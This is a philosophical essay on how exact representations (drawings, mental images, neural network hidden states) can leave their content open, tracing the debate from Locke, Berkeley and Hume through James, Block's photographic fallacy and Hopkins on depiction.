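# Determinate representations with indeterminate content

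## Properties a representation has and properties it represents

A representation is anything that presents things as being a certain way. Drawings, sentences, maps and beliefs are representations, and patterns of firing in a brain may be too. Many representations are exact in every detail as objects but leave much about what they represent unspecified.

Suppose a stick figure is 4 cm tall and drawn in black ink, with lines half a millimetre wide and two strokes slanting upward from the body. It represents a person with raised arms, but it does not represent that person as being 4 cm tall, having black skin or having limbs as thin as wire. It leaves open what the person is wearing, how tall they are and what colour their skin is, and measuring the ink would not settle these questions. The philosopher Ned Block used stick drawings to make this point in 1983, in a dispute over whether mental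 images are pictures.

### Vehicle, content and accuracy conditions

The vehicle is the thing that does the representing, in this case the marks on the paper. The content is how the vehicle represents things as being, in this case that someone has their arms up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* contrasts the contents of a bucket, which are whatever is physically inside it, with the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey. Representations have content in the newspaper sense.

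One influential way to pin content down is through accuracy conditions, the conditions under which the representation would be correct. If a fish looks blue to you and is really red, your experience is inaccurate, and it would have been accurate only if the fish were blue. This gives a simple device. Collect every possible situation in which a representation would be accurate, and call that set A. Pick a dimension, meaning a respect in which things can differ, such as height or the number of raised arms. Then go through A and note which values turn up on that dimension. The content is

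- determinate on the dimension if every situation in A has the same value,
- partly committed if several values turn up but some possible ones do not,
- non-committal if every possible value turns up.

In symbols, let D(w) be the value of dimension D in situation w, and let V be the set of possible values. The three cases depend on the set {D(w) : w in A}. It has one member, or it has several but falls short of V, or it is the whole of V. For the stick figure the results look like this:

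| Dimension | The drawing itself | Values across A | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raised arms | two slanting strokes | two | determinate |
| Angle of the arms | 40 degrees above horizontal | any raised position | partly committed |
| Height | 4 cm | any human height | non-committal |
| Colour of clothes | black ink | any colour, or no clothes | non-committal |

V should contain only the values that remain possible given the rest of the content. Merely by representing a person, the drawing rules out some heights, such as four kilometres. Considering one dimension at a time can also hide a commitment. If a second stick figure, half as tall, is added beside the first, either person could still be almost any height, but the drawing now represents one as roughly twice as tall as the other. That commitment appears only on a further dimension, the ratio of their heights.

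The device also works only on things that have accuracy conditions, and some things that carry information have none. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a car in the driveway can mislead a visitor into thinking that the neighbour is at home, but the car is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Some philosophers hold much the same about perceptual experience. For Charles Travis, seeing Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner is just having that scene in front of you, and accuracy comes in only once you take them to be having an affair. It is fairly safe to assume that drawings and beliefs have accuracy conditions, but much less safe to assume this of the insides of a neural network. Some of what researchers find there may, like the car, carry information without being accurate or inaccurate.

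### Broad and specific properties

The standard vocabulary for degrees of specificity comes from the logician W. E. Johnson's *Logic* (1921). Colour and shape are determinables, and red and circular are determinates that fall under them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* explains that these labels are relative, since red is a determinate of colour but also a determinable with scarlet under it. To be scarlet is to be red in a specific way, not to be red and have some separate property as well. Determinates at the same level under the same determinable exclude one another, so no surface is both red and blue all over.

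Johnson illustrates what a broad description leaves open with the apostles and the muses, which are both collections of more than seven. This description implies that each has more than five members, but it doesn't settle whether the number of members is divisible by four, since it fits both the twelve apostles and the nine muses. Describing a collection as having twelve members settles every question of this sort. In terms of the device, a content settles whatever holds throughout A and leaves open whatever holds in only part of it.

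The set A for a representation of a scarf as scarlet is a proper subset of the set A for a representation of it as red. The same is true of a representation of the scarf as red and woollen, even though being red and woollen is not a determinate of being red. A smaller A can reflect more precision on one dimension or a new commitment on another, so we ask about each dimension separately rather than just comparing the sizes of the sets.

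Johnson also recorded a postulate that he took to be universally adopted: the things we can describe only loosely are themselves absolutely determinate. Not everyone accepts this today, and there is a serious literature on whether some features of reality are less than fully specific. Mandik (2010), in *indeterminate determinables in reality*, separates that question from two others, one about belief and one about perceptual experience. A shape that was polygonal without being any particular kind of polygon would be a counterexample to the postulate, and Mandik guesses that most people think there are no such shapes. He expects most people to accept that someone can believe a car outside has a colour without having any belief about which colour. It is far less obvious whether someone can perceptually experience something as coloured but as no particular colour. Ink on paper and numbers in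 a computer obey Johnson's postulate whatever their content does.

### Five things that go by the name of indeterminacy

People call a representation indeterminate in at least five different situations, and they can easily shift from one to another mid-argument.

The stick figure drawing is non-committal about the figure's clothes, because its content is compatible with any clothing. *Non-commitment in mental imagery* (Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman, 2023) applies the term "non-commitment" to imagined scenes. In a typical case, from *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, someone imagines a person knocking a ball off a table and never considers what colour the ball is.

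A witness who remembers that the getaway car was red, but not whether it was crimson or scarlet, represents a broad property. Her memory is partly committed because it rules out blue. Partial commitment is harder to distinguish from non-commitment when the property is as broad as having some colour. Every car has some colour, so "a car with a colour drove off" and "a car drove off" are accurate in exactly the same situations. Comparing the situations in which representations are accurate therefore cannot distinguish representing that a thing has some colour from not representing its colour at all, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a difference.

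A representation can also spread probability over several possibilities. For example, someone hears a cry at night and gives 70 percent to a coyote and 30 percent to a human baby. It is hard to say what would make this state accurate, since the source either is a coyote or is not, and neither outcome makes 70 percent correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers think experiences reflect uncertainty in this way, which would leave some experiences with no accuracy conditions. A less drastic response is to extend the device so that each value gets a weight instead of simply being in or out. Equal weights are different from non-commitment. Someone who gives each of ten colours a tenth has a view about the colour of the ball, and would turn down a bet on crimson at five to one, while someone who has never considered the colour has no such view.

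The drawing that can be seen as a duck or as a rabbit is ambiguous. It has two contents, each with its own set A. A viewer who sees the duck does not see "a duck or a rabbit". Merging the two sets would wrongly imply that the drawing leaves the kind of animal open, when each reading specifies one.

Finally, there may be no fact about which content a vehicle has. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a darker one at a particular angle. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", points out that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture. If a reliable correlation is enough for representation, the cell represents all of them at once. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a more general view of this kind in *Author's Reply to Mace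 and Roskies*. She combines realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content, holding that the vehicles are real and that their content is a gloss that helps theorists explain what the vehicles do. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, reply that experimenters need the gloss to find the vehicles. Experimenters start with a provisional guess about what some neural activity represents, and refining the guess can lead them to move from a cell's firing rate to the timing of its spikes, or from single cells to whole populations. If Mace and Roskies are right, researchers can't identify the vehicles first and settle their contents afterwards.

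The puzzle about determinate representations with indeterminate content concerns non-commitment, broad properties and spreads of probability. In these cases the representation has one content, which leaves something open. Ambiguity and the lack of any fact about content are different problems, though they can look much like these cases to an outside observer.

### Two slips

Distinguishing vehicle from content makes two mistakes easy to describe. The first is to treat a property of the vehicle as part of the content, as a viewer would if they took the stick figure to represent a person with wire-thin arms. The second is to treat a represented property as a property of the vehicle. Someone makes this mistake if they think that imagining a red ball requires something red in the brain, or that the brain state behind an imagined ball must be vague because the ball has no particular colour.

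People rarely confuse the properties of a drawing with the properties it represents, but the distinction is harder to keep in mind with time. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) illustrate it with the Battle of New Orleans, which British troops fought in January 1815, fifteen days after a truce was signed in Belgium. Suppose that news of the defeat reaches the British commander in Calcutta on day 35, and news of the treaty only on day 40. If he went by the order of arrival, he would think that the battle came first, but he can work out the true order from the dates on the letters. The day a letter arrives is a property of the vehicle, while the date written on it is part of the content, and the two can be any length of time apart. An undated letter about the battle would still arrive on one exact day, but its content would be compatible with the battle having happened on any day before the letter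 was written.

Dennett and Kinsbourne think that the brain has the same freedom, and that forgetting this creates false mysteries. In an experiment by Kolers and von Grünau, two spots of different colours lit up one after the other in different places. Subjects saw a single spot that moved across and abruptly changed colour halfway. It seems puzzling that they could see the new colour at the halfway point, before the second spot had lit up. But this looks like precognition only if we assume that the brain represents events in the order in which it represents them as happening. If it doesn't have to, it can settle on the content "it changed colour on the way" after the second flash.

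Some philosophers make a serious case that time is an exception to this distinction. D. H. Mellor held that to see one event precede another, a person must see the first event before the second. He thought time was the only exception, since perceptions of shape and colour need not themselves be shaped or coloured. Phillips, in *Experience and time*, also treats time as special and argues that the order and timing of an experience cannot differ systematically from those of what is experienced. Dennett and Kinsbourne reject Mellor's claim but accept that it is partly right. Two frames of film may differ only in their order, so the visual system must register which signal came first to see a spot move left rather than right. They argue that once a local circuit has done this, the result "left to right" can travel around the brain with no particular timing. They cite experiments by Efron in which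 subjects easily distinguished sounds, flashes and vibrations that differed only in the order of two parts, even when the interval was far too short for them to report the order. These results fit a local circuit that uses order early on, but they do not rule out that conscious experience has a temporal order of its own, which is closer to what Phillips defends.

Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, gives the general warning that we should not suppose that the properties of vehicles must carry over into what they represent, or the reverse. This leaves room for timing to help fix a content, as the two frames of film show, but whether it does in a given case has to be argued. Hurley was concerned with structure rather than detail. A person's thoughts have parts that recombine, so that someone who can think that Ann admires Bob can also think that Bob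 admires Ann, and some philosophers infer that the brain states behind the thoughts must have parts like the words of a sentence. To Hurley, they seem to be confusing content with vehicle. She imagines a thinker called Marlowe who reasons and argues normally, but whose head contains only a trained network with no sentence-like structure. It would be odd to conclude from the structure of his vehicles that Marlowe does not think.

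### The hidden state of a network

Artificial neural networks, such as image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots, process an input in layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, from earlier layers and uses it to compute later ones. This list is the network's hidden state at that layer. A language model has one hidden state at every layer for each word, or piece of a word, in the text. Baker and colleagues call such states "internal states", a useful term because it applies whether or not the states represent anything.

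A hidden state is an extreme case of a determinate vehicle. Someone drawing a stick figure can leave the paper blank where the clothes would go, but a hidden state is a list of numbers with no blanks. Every coordinate has an exact value, down to the last digit the computer stores. Every weighted sum of coordinates does too, so the state also has an exact position along every direction (every line through the space of possible hidden states). Zero is also an exact value, and nothing in the arithmetic reserves it for "not specified".

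Researchers who study the insides of networks have often used one word for both vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction to the distinction for people in this field, collects examples of the word "feature", which in some passages means something inside the network, such as a curve detector or a direction, and in others something in the picture, such as fur or a dog's snout. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content" to clear up the same confusion. Researchers are starting to adopt them. For example, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses Hurley's distinction to mark the limits of its claim about moving hidden states from one model to another.

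Suppose a language model reads a sentence about a ball rolling off a table, and the sentence doesn't mention the ball's colour. Suppose also that researchers have found a direction in the model's hidden states along which states for red balls lie toward one end and states for blue balls toward the other. They might have found it by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the hidden state. Every hidden state has a position along this direction, so the state for the ball of unstated colour has one too, perhaps slightly nearer the red end. Inferring from this position alone that the model represents the ball as reddish is the same mistake as inferring that a person drawn as a 4 cm stick figure is 4 cm tall. The model might still represent the ball as reddish, because a representation's own properties sometimes determine what it represents, but showing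 this would take more evidence than the position.

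## The view that a particular image must have particular content

The stick figure leaves a person's height open because nobody takes the height of the drawing for the height of the person. Some philosophers have thought that mental images cannot leave such details open. On their view, to imagine a man is to have something like a copy of a man in mind, and because the copy has an exact shape and colour, so does the man it pictures. The view grew out of a dispute over how people can think about men or triangles in general.

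### Locke's general triangle

The English philosopher John Locke held in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that people think with ideas and that a general word such as "triangle" stands for a general idea. While arguing that children know about particular things before general truths, he wrote that general ideas are hard to form and that even the idea of a triangle takes some skill. He said it must be neither right-angled nor oblique, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene (with three, two or no equal sides), but "all and none of these at once". He called it something imperfect that cannot exist, put together from parts of inconsistent ideas.

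Locke's phrase conflates several different contents. An idea of a triangle that is equilateral, isosceles and scalene at once would not be accurate in any possible situation, so its set A is empty. An idea of a triangle that is none of the three also has an empty A, since every triangle is one of them. But an idea that is non-committal about the lengths of the sides is accurate of every triangle. Only an idea of that kind would help anyone think about triangles in general. Locke's wording suggests the impossible ideas, and Berkeley, his most famous critic, interpreted it that way.

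### What Berkeley could and could not imagine

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), replied that he had no such ideas. He could imagine a man with two heads, or the upper half of a man joined to the body of a horse. He could also imagine a hand or an eye by itself, but it always had "some particular shape and colour". Any man he imagined was white, black or tawny, straight or crooked, and tall, short or middle-sized.

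This report relies on a distinction between two things people call abstraction. Berkeley accepted that we can separate in thought things that could exist separately, such as a nose and the rest of the face. He denied that we can separate qualities that could not exist apart, such as motion and a moving body. He also argued that the rival account has odd consequences. The abstract idea of a man would have to include colour, because every man has some colour, but no particular colour, because men do not all share one. The abstract idea of an animal would include a body that had no hair, feathers or scales but was not naked either. Locke had described forming abstract ideas as hard work, and Berkeley asked when anyone does it. Adults don't notice themselves doing it, so children must do it, but he found it hard to believe that two children cannot chat about their sugar-plums until they have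 "tacked together numberless inconsistencies".

This argument works against an idea of an animal that is neither covered nor naked, but not against an idea that leaves open whether the animal is covered. To rule out the second kind of idea, Berkeley relied mainly on introspection, and he invited his readers to introspect too.

Readers who examine their own mental images may find different things. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James describes a survey in which Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and report how bright, sharp and colourful the image was. Most of the scientists he asked first protested that they knew nothing of mental imagery, while many people he met in general society described their images in minute detail and full colour. James thought such differences had probably helped to prolong the dispute between Berkeley and Locke. If so,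 one person's failure to find a general image is weak evidence about other people's minds.

### How one triangle can stand for all of them

Berkeley agreed that people think and prove things about triangles in general, and denied only that they need an abstract idea to do it. A geometer who wants to show how to cut a line in half draws, say, a black line one inch long. The line is particular, but the geometer uses it to stand for all lines, and whatever the demonstration establishes about it holds for them too. For Berkeley, a sign's universality lies in its relation to the many things it stands for, so the sign itself can be fully specific.

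This raises the question of how a proof about one triangle can tell us anything about the rest. Berkeley takes the theorem that the three angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and supposes that someone proves it with an isosceles right triangle in mind. His answer is to check which features of the triangle the proof uses. In one standard proof, we draw a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side. The angles that this line makes with the two sides meeting at the corner are equal to the triangle's other two angles. Together with the angle at the corner, they form a straight line, which is 180 degrees. No step depends on the right angle or the equal sides, so the proof would have worked without them. A proof that the two smaller angles are 45 degrees each would need both features, and it would not apply to other triangles.

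Berkeley then concedes that a person can consider a figure "merely as triangular", without attending to its particular angles or sides, since we do not consider everything we perceive. The content of such a thought does not specify the figure's angles, whatever image the thinker has in mind. Berkeley can still hold that the image pictures a triangle of one definite shape. But the image and the thought that uses it then have different contents, and only the image's content has to be specific.

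In *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume called Berkeley's account one of the greatest discoveries of recent years and tried to explain the psychology behind it. He argued that when we notice that several objects resemble one another, we give them the same name. Hearing the name later brings back the idea of one of them, in full detail, along with a "custom", a habit of recalling the others when we need them. The others are in the mind "only in power", meaning that we can recall them but are not actually thinking of them, much as someone who knows a poem by heart can recall all of it from the first line.

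Suppose the word "triangle" calls up an equilateral triangle, and someone claims that the three angles of a triangle are equal. The claim is true of the triangle in mind, but according to Hume, triangles with unequal sides "immediately crowd in upon us" and we see that the claim is false. Custom therefore works as a search for counterexamples. It sometimes fails, especially with complicated ideas, and Hume thought these failures often lead to false reasoning.

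Hume gives the example of an image of an equilateral triangle an inch high, which can serve for thoughts about figures, straight-sided figures, regular figures, triangles, or equilateral triangles. Each of the five terms revives a different habit of recall. Someone thinking about figures is ready to recall circles and squares, while someone thinking about equilateral triangles is not. The thought about figures therefore leaves the number of sides open, even though the image has three.

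A common objection is that this explanation assumes what it should explain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone uses a mental picture of Winston Churchill to represent all British prime ministers. To choose that use, the person must surely already have a general concept of a prime minister. Berkeley faces this objection because his geometer chooses what the line will stand for. Hume is in a better position because his thinker doesn't choose anything, and the name triggers a habit. The habit must still bring up triangles rather than other things an inch high, and Hume's answer is that it follows resemblance, which needs no prior concept. He notes that blue is more like green than scarlet, although blue and green have no separate ingredient in common. But any two things resemble each other in many ways, so the past use of the name must mostly determine which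 resemblance the habit follows.

### Hume's arguments that ideas are exact

Hume did not want to rely on introspection alone, so he gave three arguments that nobody can form an idea of a quantity or quality without forming a precise idea of its degree.

Hume's separability argument starts from the principle that we can separate two things in thought only if they are different. A line's precise length is not different from the line, so we cannot remove the length and keep an idea of the line. Hume is right that an exact length is not an extra part added to a line, and it follows that every line has an exact length. But a representation of a line need not specify one, as the word "line" shows. Hume would answer that an idea is nothing like a word, and his argument works only if that is right.

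Hume's copy argument is more direct. Nothing can appear to the senses without an exact degree of every quality. Ideas are copies of what appears to the senses and differ from it only in being weaker and less vivid, so they must be exact as well. Hume anticipates the objection that some sensations are confused, and replies that the confusion comes from their being faint and unsteady.

His remaining argument is about possibility. A real triangle whose sides had no precise proportions would be absurd, and we can't form a clear idea of anything absurd, so we can't form an idea of a triangle with no precise proportions. This seems right, but an idea of a triangle that lacks precise proportions is different from an idea that does not include the proportions. Let R(p) mean that an idea represents that p. We can't infer R(not equilateral) from not-R(equilateral), because an idea can represent a triangle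 without representing it either as equilateral or as not equilateral.

*How many stripes are on the tiger in my dreams?* (Fink, 2019) has as its epigraph a joke by Jorge Luis Borges that relies on this confusion. Borges closes his eyes and sees a flock of birds for about a second. He reasons that there were fewer than ten and more than one, but that he did not see nine, eight, or any other number in between. A whole number between one and ten that is none of these is inconceivable, so someone must know the real number, and therefore God exists. The joke treats "I did not see nine birds" as if it meant "I saw birds that were not nine in number".

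Hume had another argument for his conclusion. He held that forming the idea of an object is the same as forming an idea, because the idea's reference to the object is an external label that makes no difference to the idea itself. Everything that exists is individual, including ideas, so every idea must be exact. This is Johnson's postulate applied to ideas, and it is hard to dispute as a claim about ideas as things. Hume himself concluded that abstract ideas are "in themselves individual" but can become general in their representation.

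### From a particular idea to a particular content

If an idea is exact only as a thing, it could still leave open what its object is like, in the way that ink on paper does. Berkeley and Hume need another premise to rule this out, and the best candidate is that ideas represent by resembling:

1. Every idea has an exact value on every dimension.
2. An idea pictures its object as having exactly the values that the idea itself has.
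3. So every idea pictures its object as having an exact value on every dimension.

The argument is valid with the middle premise, but without it the argument moves from the properties of the vehicle to those of the content without justification. There is a reason to accept that premise for ideas, though it is clearly false of ink drawings. A drawing has a weight and a chemical make-up that have nothing to do with what it shows, but ideas, as Berkeley and Hume thought of them, have no such independent properties. Hume writes that even the general idea of a line has a precise length "in its appearance in the mind". If an idea of red is just a faint appearance of red, it is hard to see how the shade it has could differ from the shade it shows.

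An image need not resemble what it pictures in every respect. Hume holds that ideas are fainter than sensations, yet remembering a dazzling light is not the same as imagining a dim one. The premise therefore has to specify which respects count. A more careful version is that whenever an image pictures a quality by having that quality, it pictures the exact degree that it has. An image that pictures colour by being coloured would then have to picture one exact shade, but it could leave the coloured thing's weight unspecified. This is a substantial claim, and probably the strongest defensible version of the premise.

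It still faces two difficulties. One is that the match has to be exact. If a painted patch can stand for any red close enough to its own, its content covers a range of shades, however precise its own shade is. The other comes from Hume's explanation of how we distinguish shape from colour. When we see a globe of white marble, we cannot separate its colour from its form. Once we have also seen a black globe and a white cube, we notice that the white globe resembles one in shape and the other in colour. To think about its shape alone, we keep the whole image in mind along with its resemblance to the black globe. But if such comparisons determine which resemblances count, the image alone does not determine what it represents, and Hume must explain more than generality by how images are used.

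Hume could meet the demand for an exact match with his claim that ideas copy sensations in everything except strength. His case would then depend mostly on the copy argument, and whether memory and imagination copy sensations that faithfully is a factual question.

### Blurred images

James thought the "slightest introspective glance" was enough to answer Hume's view. He pointed out that Hume must have had images of his own books without seeing every word and letter on the pages. He complained that Hume had derived the exactness of ideas from a theory instead of observing it.

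James quotes at length from a book on Hume by the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. Huxley held that nearly all memories are sketches rather than portraits, with the main features clear and the lesser ones obscure or missing. He suggested that general ideas form the way a photographer makes a composite portrait. Six people sit in turn before the same photographic plate, each for a sixth of the normal exposure. The features they share come out strongly, and the features that differ stay vague. Similarly, if a series of experiences agree in six features and differ in four, repetition strengthens the six while the other four interfere with one another. An anatomist who studies many specimens of a new animal can end up with a vivid image that matches none of them and is "more or less, a mean of the series".

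Averaging does not by itself produce general content. The mean of several heights is one exact height, and an image of a man of that height would be an image of Berkeley's middle-sized man. A composite photograph comes closer because it keeps some of the variation, showing the six noses as a smear. But the smear is also exact, since each point on the plate has a definite shade of grey. On a strict reading of the resemblance theory, the photograph would be a picture of one person with a smeared face. To see it as a generic portrait, the viewer has to take the smear as a sign that noses differ, which again depends on how the viewer uses the picture.

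James accepted Huxley's blurred images but denied that they were general ideas. He preferred the account of the French writer Hippolyte Taine, who had once looked at twenty or thirty araucarias (monkey puzzle trees) in Kew Gardens. Taine's memories of the trees had blurred together into a vague image, but his idea of the species was perfectly clear, and he always recognised an araucaria afterwards. He concluded that the vague image was still a sketch of a single tree, whereas the idea applied to the whole class.

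In James's words, a blurred picture is just as much "a single mental fact" as a sharp one. He could mean an absent friend alone even if his image of the friend was indistinct, and he could mean all mankind while having a very sharp image of one man. He thought that what he meant depended on a "fringe" of felt relations surrounding the image. So James agrees with Berkeley that generality comes from something other than the image, and he rejects Hume's claim that the image is complete in every detail. He doesn't explain what a blurred image pictures where it is blurred, and later critics of mental pictures raised this problem.

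### The striped tiger

Many people assume that imagining something involves a picture-like representation in the mind or brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* calls this the picture theory and lists J. M. Shorter (1952), Daniel Dennett (1969) and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn (from 1973) among its opponents. One well-known argument against it uses a tiger, the example that Dennett made famous. Brown (2013) asks readers to think of a tiger and then to give the number of its stripes. Most people find that their tiger had stripes but no specific number of them. The argument runs:

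1. If mental images are pictures, then someone who imagines a striped tiger has a mental picture of a striped tiger.
2. A picture of a striped tiger must show it with a definite number of stripes.
3. A person can imagine a striped tiger without imagining it with any definite number of stripes.
4. So mental images are not pictures, at least in such cases.

Berkeley and Hume would have accepted premise 2. They believed that we think in images and concluded that whatever we imagine is specific in every detail. The modern critics observe that what we imagine is often unspecific, and conclude that we don't imagine in pictures.

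Fink gives the usual reasons for premise 2. Images represent by sharing structure with their objects, so an image has to look at least somewhat like what it shows. Only a concrete thing can have a look, and a concrete thing is determinate in its details. This argument again appeals to resemblance, and it needs at least one restriction. In Fink's example, one can count 13 stripes in a drawing of Tony the Tiger, the cereal mascot. The drawing does not settle how many stripes Tony has, because it hides his lower half and the back of his head, and two visible stripes might be ends of the same one. The premise should therefore cover only the stripes on the side in view.

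The evidence for premise 3 is that people cannot answer the question. Fink describes waking from a dream about a tiger and being unable to say how many stripes it had, or even whether the number was odd or even. He is certain, though, that there were not 3 stripes, or 300, and he illustrates his confidence with a bell curve centred on 60. So if the dream's content leaves the exact number open, it still rules out some numbers. The inability to answer also supports the premise only if people notice everything in their images, which anyone who thinks that the stripes are there but unnoticed will deny. Another possible response is that the number keeps changing, but Fink replies that the same puzzle arises when we ask how many stripes there were at one exact moment.

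Critics who accept the conclusion need a different account of mental images. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination*, Dennett and Pylyshyn defend descriptionalism, on which mental images represent roughly as language does. This view easily accounts for the stripes, because the phrase "a striped tiger" fits a tiger with any number of them. But the tiger argument gives descriptionalism only limited support. The philosopher Elliott Sober grants that pictures are limited by being so specific, but replies that this counts at best against theories on which the mind uses only pictures. Pictures could still play a part, as they do in Berkeley and Hume's mixed theory, which combines an image with a way of using it. Berkeley and Hume could say that the imagined tiger has a definite number of stripes but the thinker considers it merely as striped.

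Premise 2 also blurs the difference between how many stripe-shaped marks a picture has and how many stripes it presents the tiger as having. The number of marks is definite, but the argument also needs the claim that the picture presents the tiger as having that many stripes. Ned Block rejects this further claim in his defence of mental pictures.

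## The view that a determinate picture can leave questions open

The striped tiger argument depends on the premise that a picture of a striped tiger must show it with a definite number of stripes. Ned Block attacked this premise in 1983, in a dispute between descriptionalists and pictorialists, who defend the picture theory. He thought many descriptionalists had relied on a mistake he called the photographic fallacy.

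### The photographic fallacy

The fallacy is to assume that all pictures represent as photographs do. A sharp photograph of a tiger in good light records every stripe on the near side, whether or not the photographer cared about them. When a photograph omits stripes, the reason is usually optical, such as grass in the way or poor focus. If pictures could leave details open only in these ways, anyone who imagined a tiger in clear view would have to imagine it with a definite number of visible stripes.

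Line drawings can leave details open in another way. A stick figure leaves open what, if anything, the person is wearing, even though nothing blocks the view of the person's chest and the lines are sharp. Nobody who understands stick figures concludes that the person is naked because no clothes are drawn.

Suppose a cartoonist draws a tiger and adds seven quick strokes along its side. Viewers who know the style will take the strokes to mean that the tiger is striped, not that it has seven stripes. So a picture with an exact number of strokes need not show a tiger with a definite number of stripes, and the argument against mental pictures fails.

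It doesn't follow that mental images are pictures. Descriptions can also leave the number open, so the missing number is no evidence for either side. Descriptionalists could revive the argument with evidence that mental images are more like photographs than cartoons.

Fink acknowledges Block's worry about arguments for exact images, and says that the case for images in experience rests on other features, such as being spread out in space and time and having no grammar. But Fink's version of the puzzle is harder for Block to answer, because it concerns what a dream is like for the dreamer. A brain state can have seven stripe-like parts without anyone being aware of them, but if the picture is something that appears to the dreamer, we would expect its parts to appear too. Pictorialists usually mean a brain state, and don't believe that an inner eye looks at a literal picture.

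### Which properties of the marks carry content

A drawing has content only within a system of depiction, which connects marks to content much as a language connects words to meanings. In a given system, only some properties of the marks carry content. We can test a property by changing it alone and checking whether A, the set of situations in which the drawing would be accurate, also changes. Redrawing a stick figure in blue ink leaves A unchanged, but pointing the arm strokes downward changes it.

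This is why a black-and-white drawing and a colour painting of the same scene can both be perfectly accurate. The drawing doesn't present the scene as grey, because its system doesn't use the shade of a mark to stand for a colour. In *Explaining Depiction*, Hopkins likewise describes charcoal drawings as neutral about the colours of the things they show.

A drawing in black ink can represent colours through other properties of its marks. By convention, engravers of coats of arms use vertical lines for red, horizontal lines for blue, dots for gold and a plain area for silver. So a blank patch inside an engraved shield represents silver, while an equally blank patch where a stick figure's shirt would be leaves the shirt's colour open.

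Almost any property of a mark can carry content if people decide to use it that way. Hopkins adapts an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke in which a graph tracks the temperature of a colourless gas. Most graphs would show the temperature by the line's height alone, but in this one the line's thickness, hue, saturation and brightness could also help determine the temperature shown, each with its own weight. Someone who read only the height would get the wrong temperatures.

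We can write A(m, s) for the set A that marks m have under system s. The same marks may leave a question open under one system and settle it under another, so we can't find out what they leave open by measuring the marks alone.

What a picture is of can also mislead us. Philosophers distinguish a picture's singular content, the individuals it is of, from its attributive content, the properties it ascribes to them. A print of the Great Sphinx, for example, is of one particular statue and represents it as having no nose and a certain position relative to the pyramids. The artist's intentions largely determine which individual a picture is of, while the arrangement of the marks matters more to which properties it ascribes. Suppose someone draws a stick figure of Ann, who is wearing a red coat. The coat has an exact colour, but the drawing doesn't ascribe that colour to it and would be just as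 accurate if the coat were green.

### How little a picture can show

Hopkins argues that a picture can leave out only so much, though stick figures may suggest otherwise. On his view, a picture of a triangle or a table always shows something more specific, such as an isosceles triangle or a three-legged table with a square top. He also thinks that no picture shows a table of completely exact shape, since the detail in any picture's content must be limited. In terms of accuracy conditions, the set A for a picture of a triangle always includes triangles of more than one exact shape, but never triangles of every shape.

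Not everyone accepts that pictures can leave shapes open. Hopkins notes that Dennett allowed it only when the picture gives the table some property that obscures its shape, such as being covered by a tablecloth. This is close to the assumption Block criticised, because it requires something to be in the way. According to Hopkins, the philosopher Nelson Goodman also seems committed to denying that pictures can leave shapes open. Goodman thought that in pictorial systems, even the tiniest differences in many of a mark's properties affect what it represents.

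Hopkins explains the minimum of detail through resemblance. Suppose you look at a pyramid through a misty window and trace its edges on the glass. The tracing is flat and colourless, so it differs from the pyramid in most respects, but from where you stand it takes up the same spread of directions as the pyramid. Geometers call this spread a solid angle, and Hopkins calls it the object's outline shape at that point. He thinks seeing a pyramid in the tracing means experiencing the tracing as resembling a pyramid in outline shape.

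The resembled thing need not be fully specific. We can see a rock as resembling a face without seeing it as resembling a face of any exact shape. But Hopkins thinks we can't see the rock as resembling just an irregular many-sided solid, with no more specific shape, and he says the same about outline shape. Many other visible properties come with a fairly specific outline. A horse's outline depends on where its legs are, how long its mane is and whether it is wearing a saddle, so a picture that shows a horse will usually be specific about several of these at once.

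The exactness of the vehicle cannot set this minimum, because the printed word "triangle" also has an exact shape, yet it applies to triangles of every kind. Geometrical resemblance doesn't set it either. A small pyramid nearby and a large one far away can have the same outline shape, and a triangle drawn on paper matches the outline of many differently shaped triangles tilted toward or away from the viewer. Resemblance alone therefore leaves more possibilities open than the picture does.

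The minimum must then depend on what viewers can see in a picture. Hopkins's theory allows this, because it says a picture depicts something only if a suitable viewer would see that thing in it under the intended viewing conditions. But his argument that experienced resemblance cannot be very unspecific relies on examples, and he admits that it leaves the limit imprecise. Someone who claimed to see a mark as resembling merely some triangle or other would disagree with him about experience, and it is hard to see how geometry could settle that disagreement.

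Berkeley's geometer seems to be a counterexample, since he draws one triangle and uses it to stand for all triangles. Hopkins could reply that the drawing still depicts a triangle of roughly one shape, and that the generality belongs to the proof. Hopkins's minimum still doesn't save the argument about the tiger. A picture may have to show whether the stripes are few and broad or many and narrow, but it can do that without showing 54 stripes rather than 55.

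Sentences leave things open much more easily than pictures do. "There is a table in the room" doesn't specify the table's shape or the number of its legs, and a speaker can add one of these details without the other. A person who draws the table from the side has to decide how to show both. Hopkins adds that a picture always shows things from some point of view, though the point of view can be vague too. A child's drawing of a house might show it from the front without specifying a more exact position. A description needs no point of view, and it can mention things that nobody could see.

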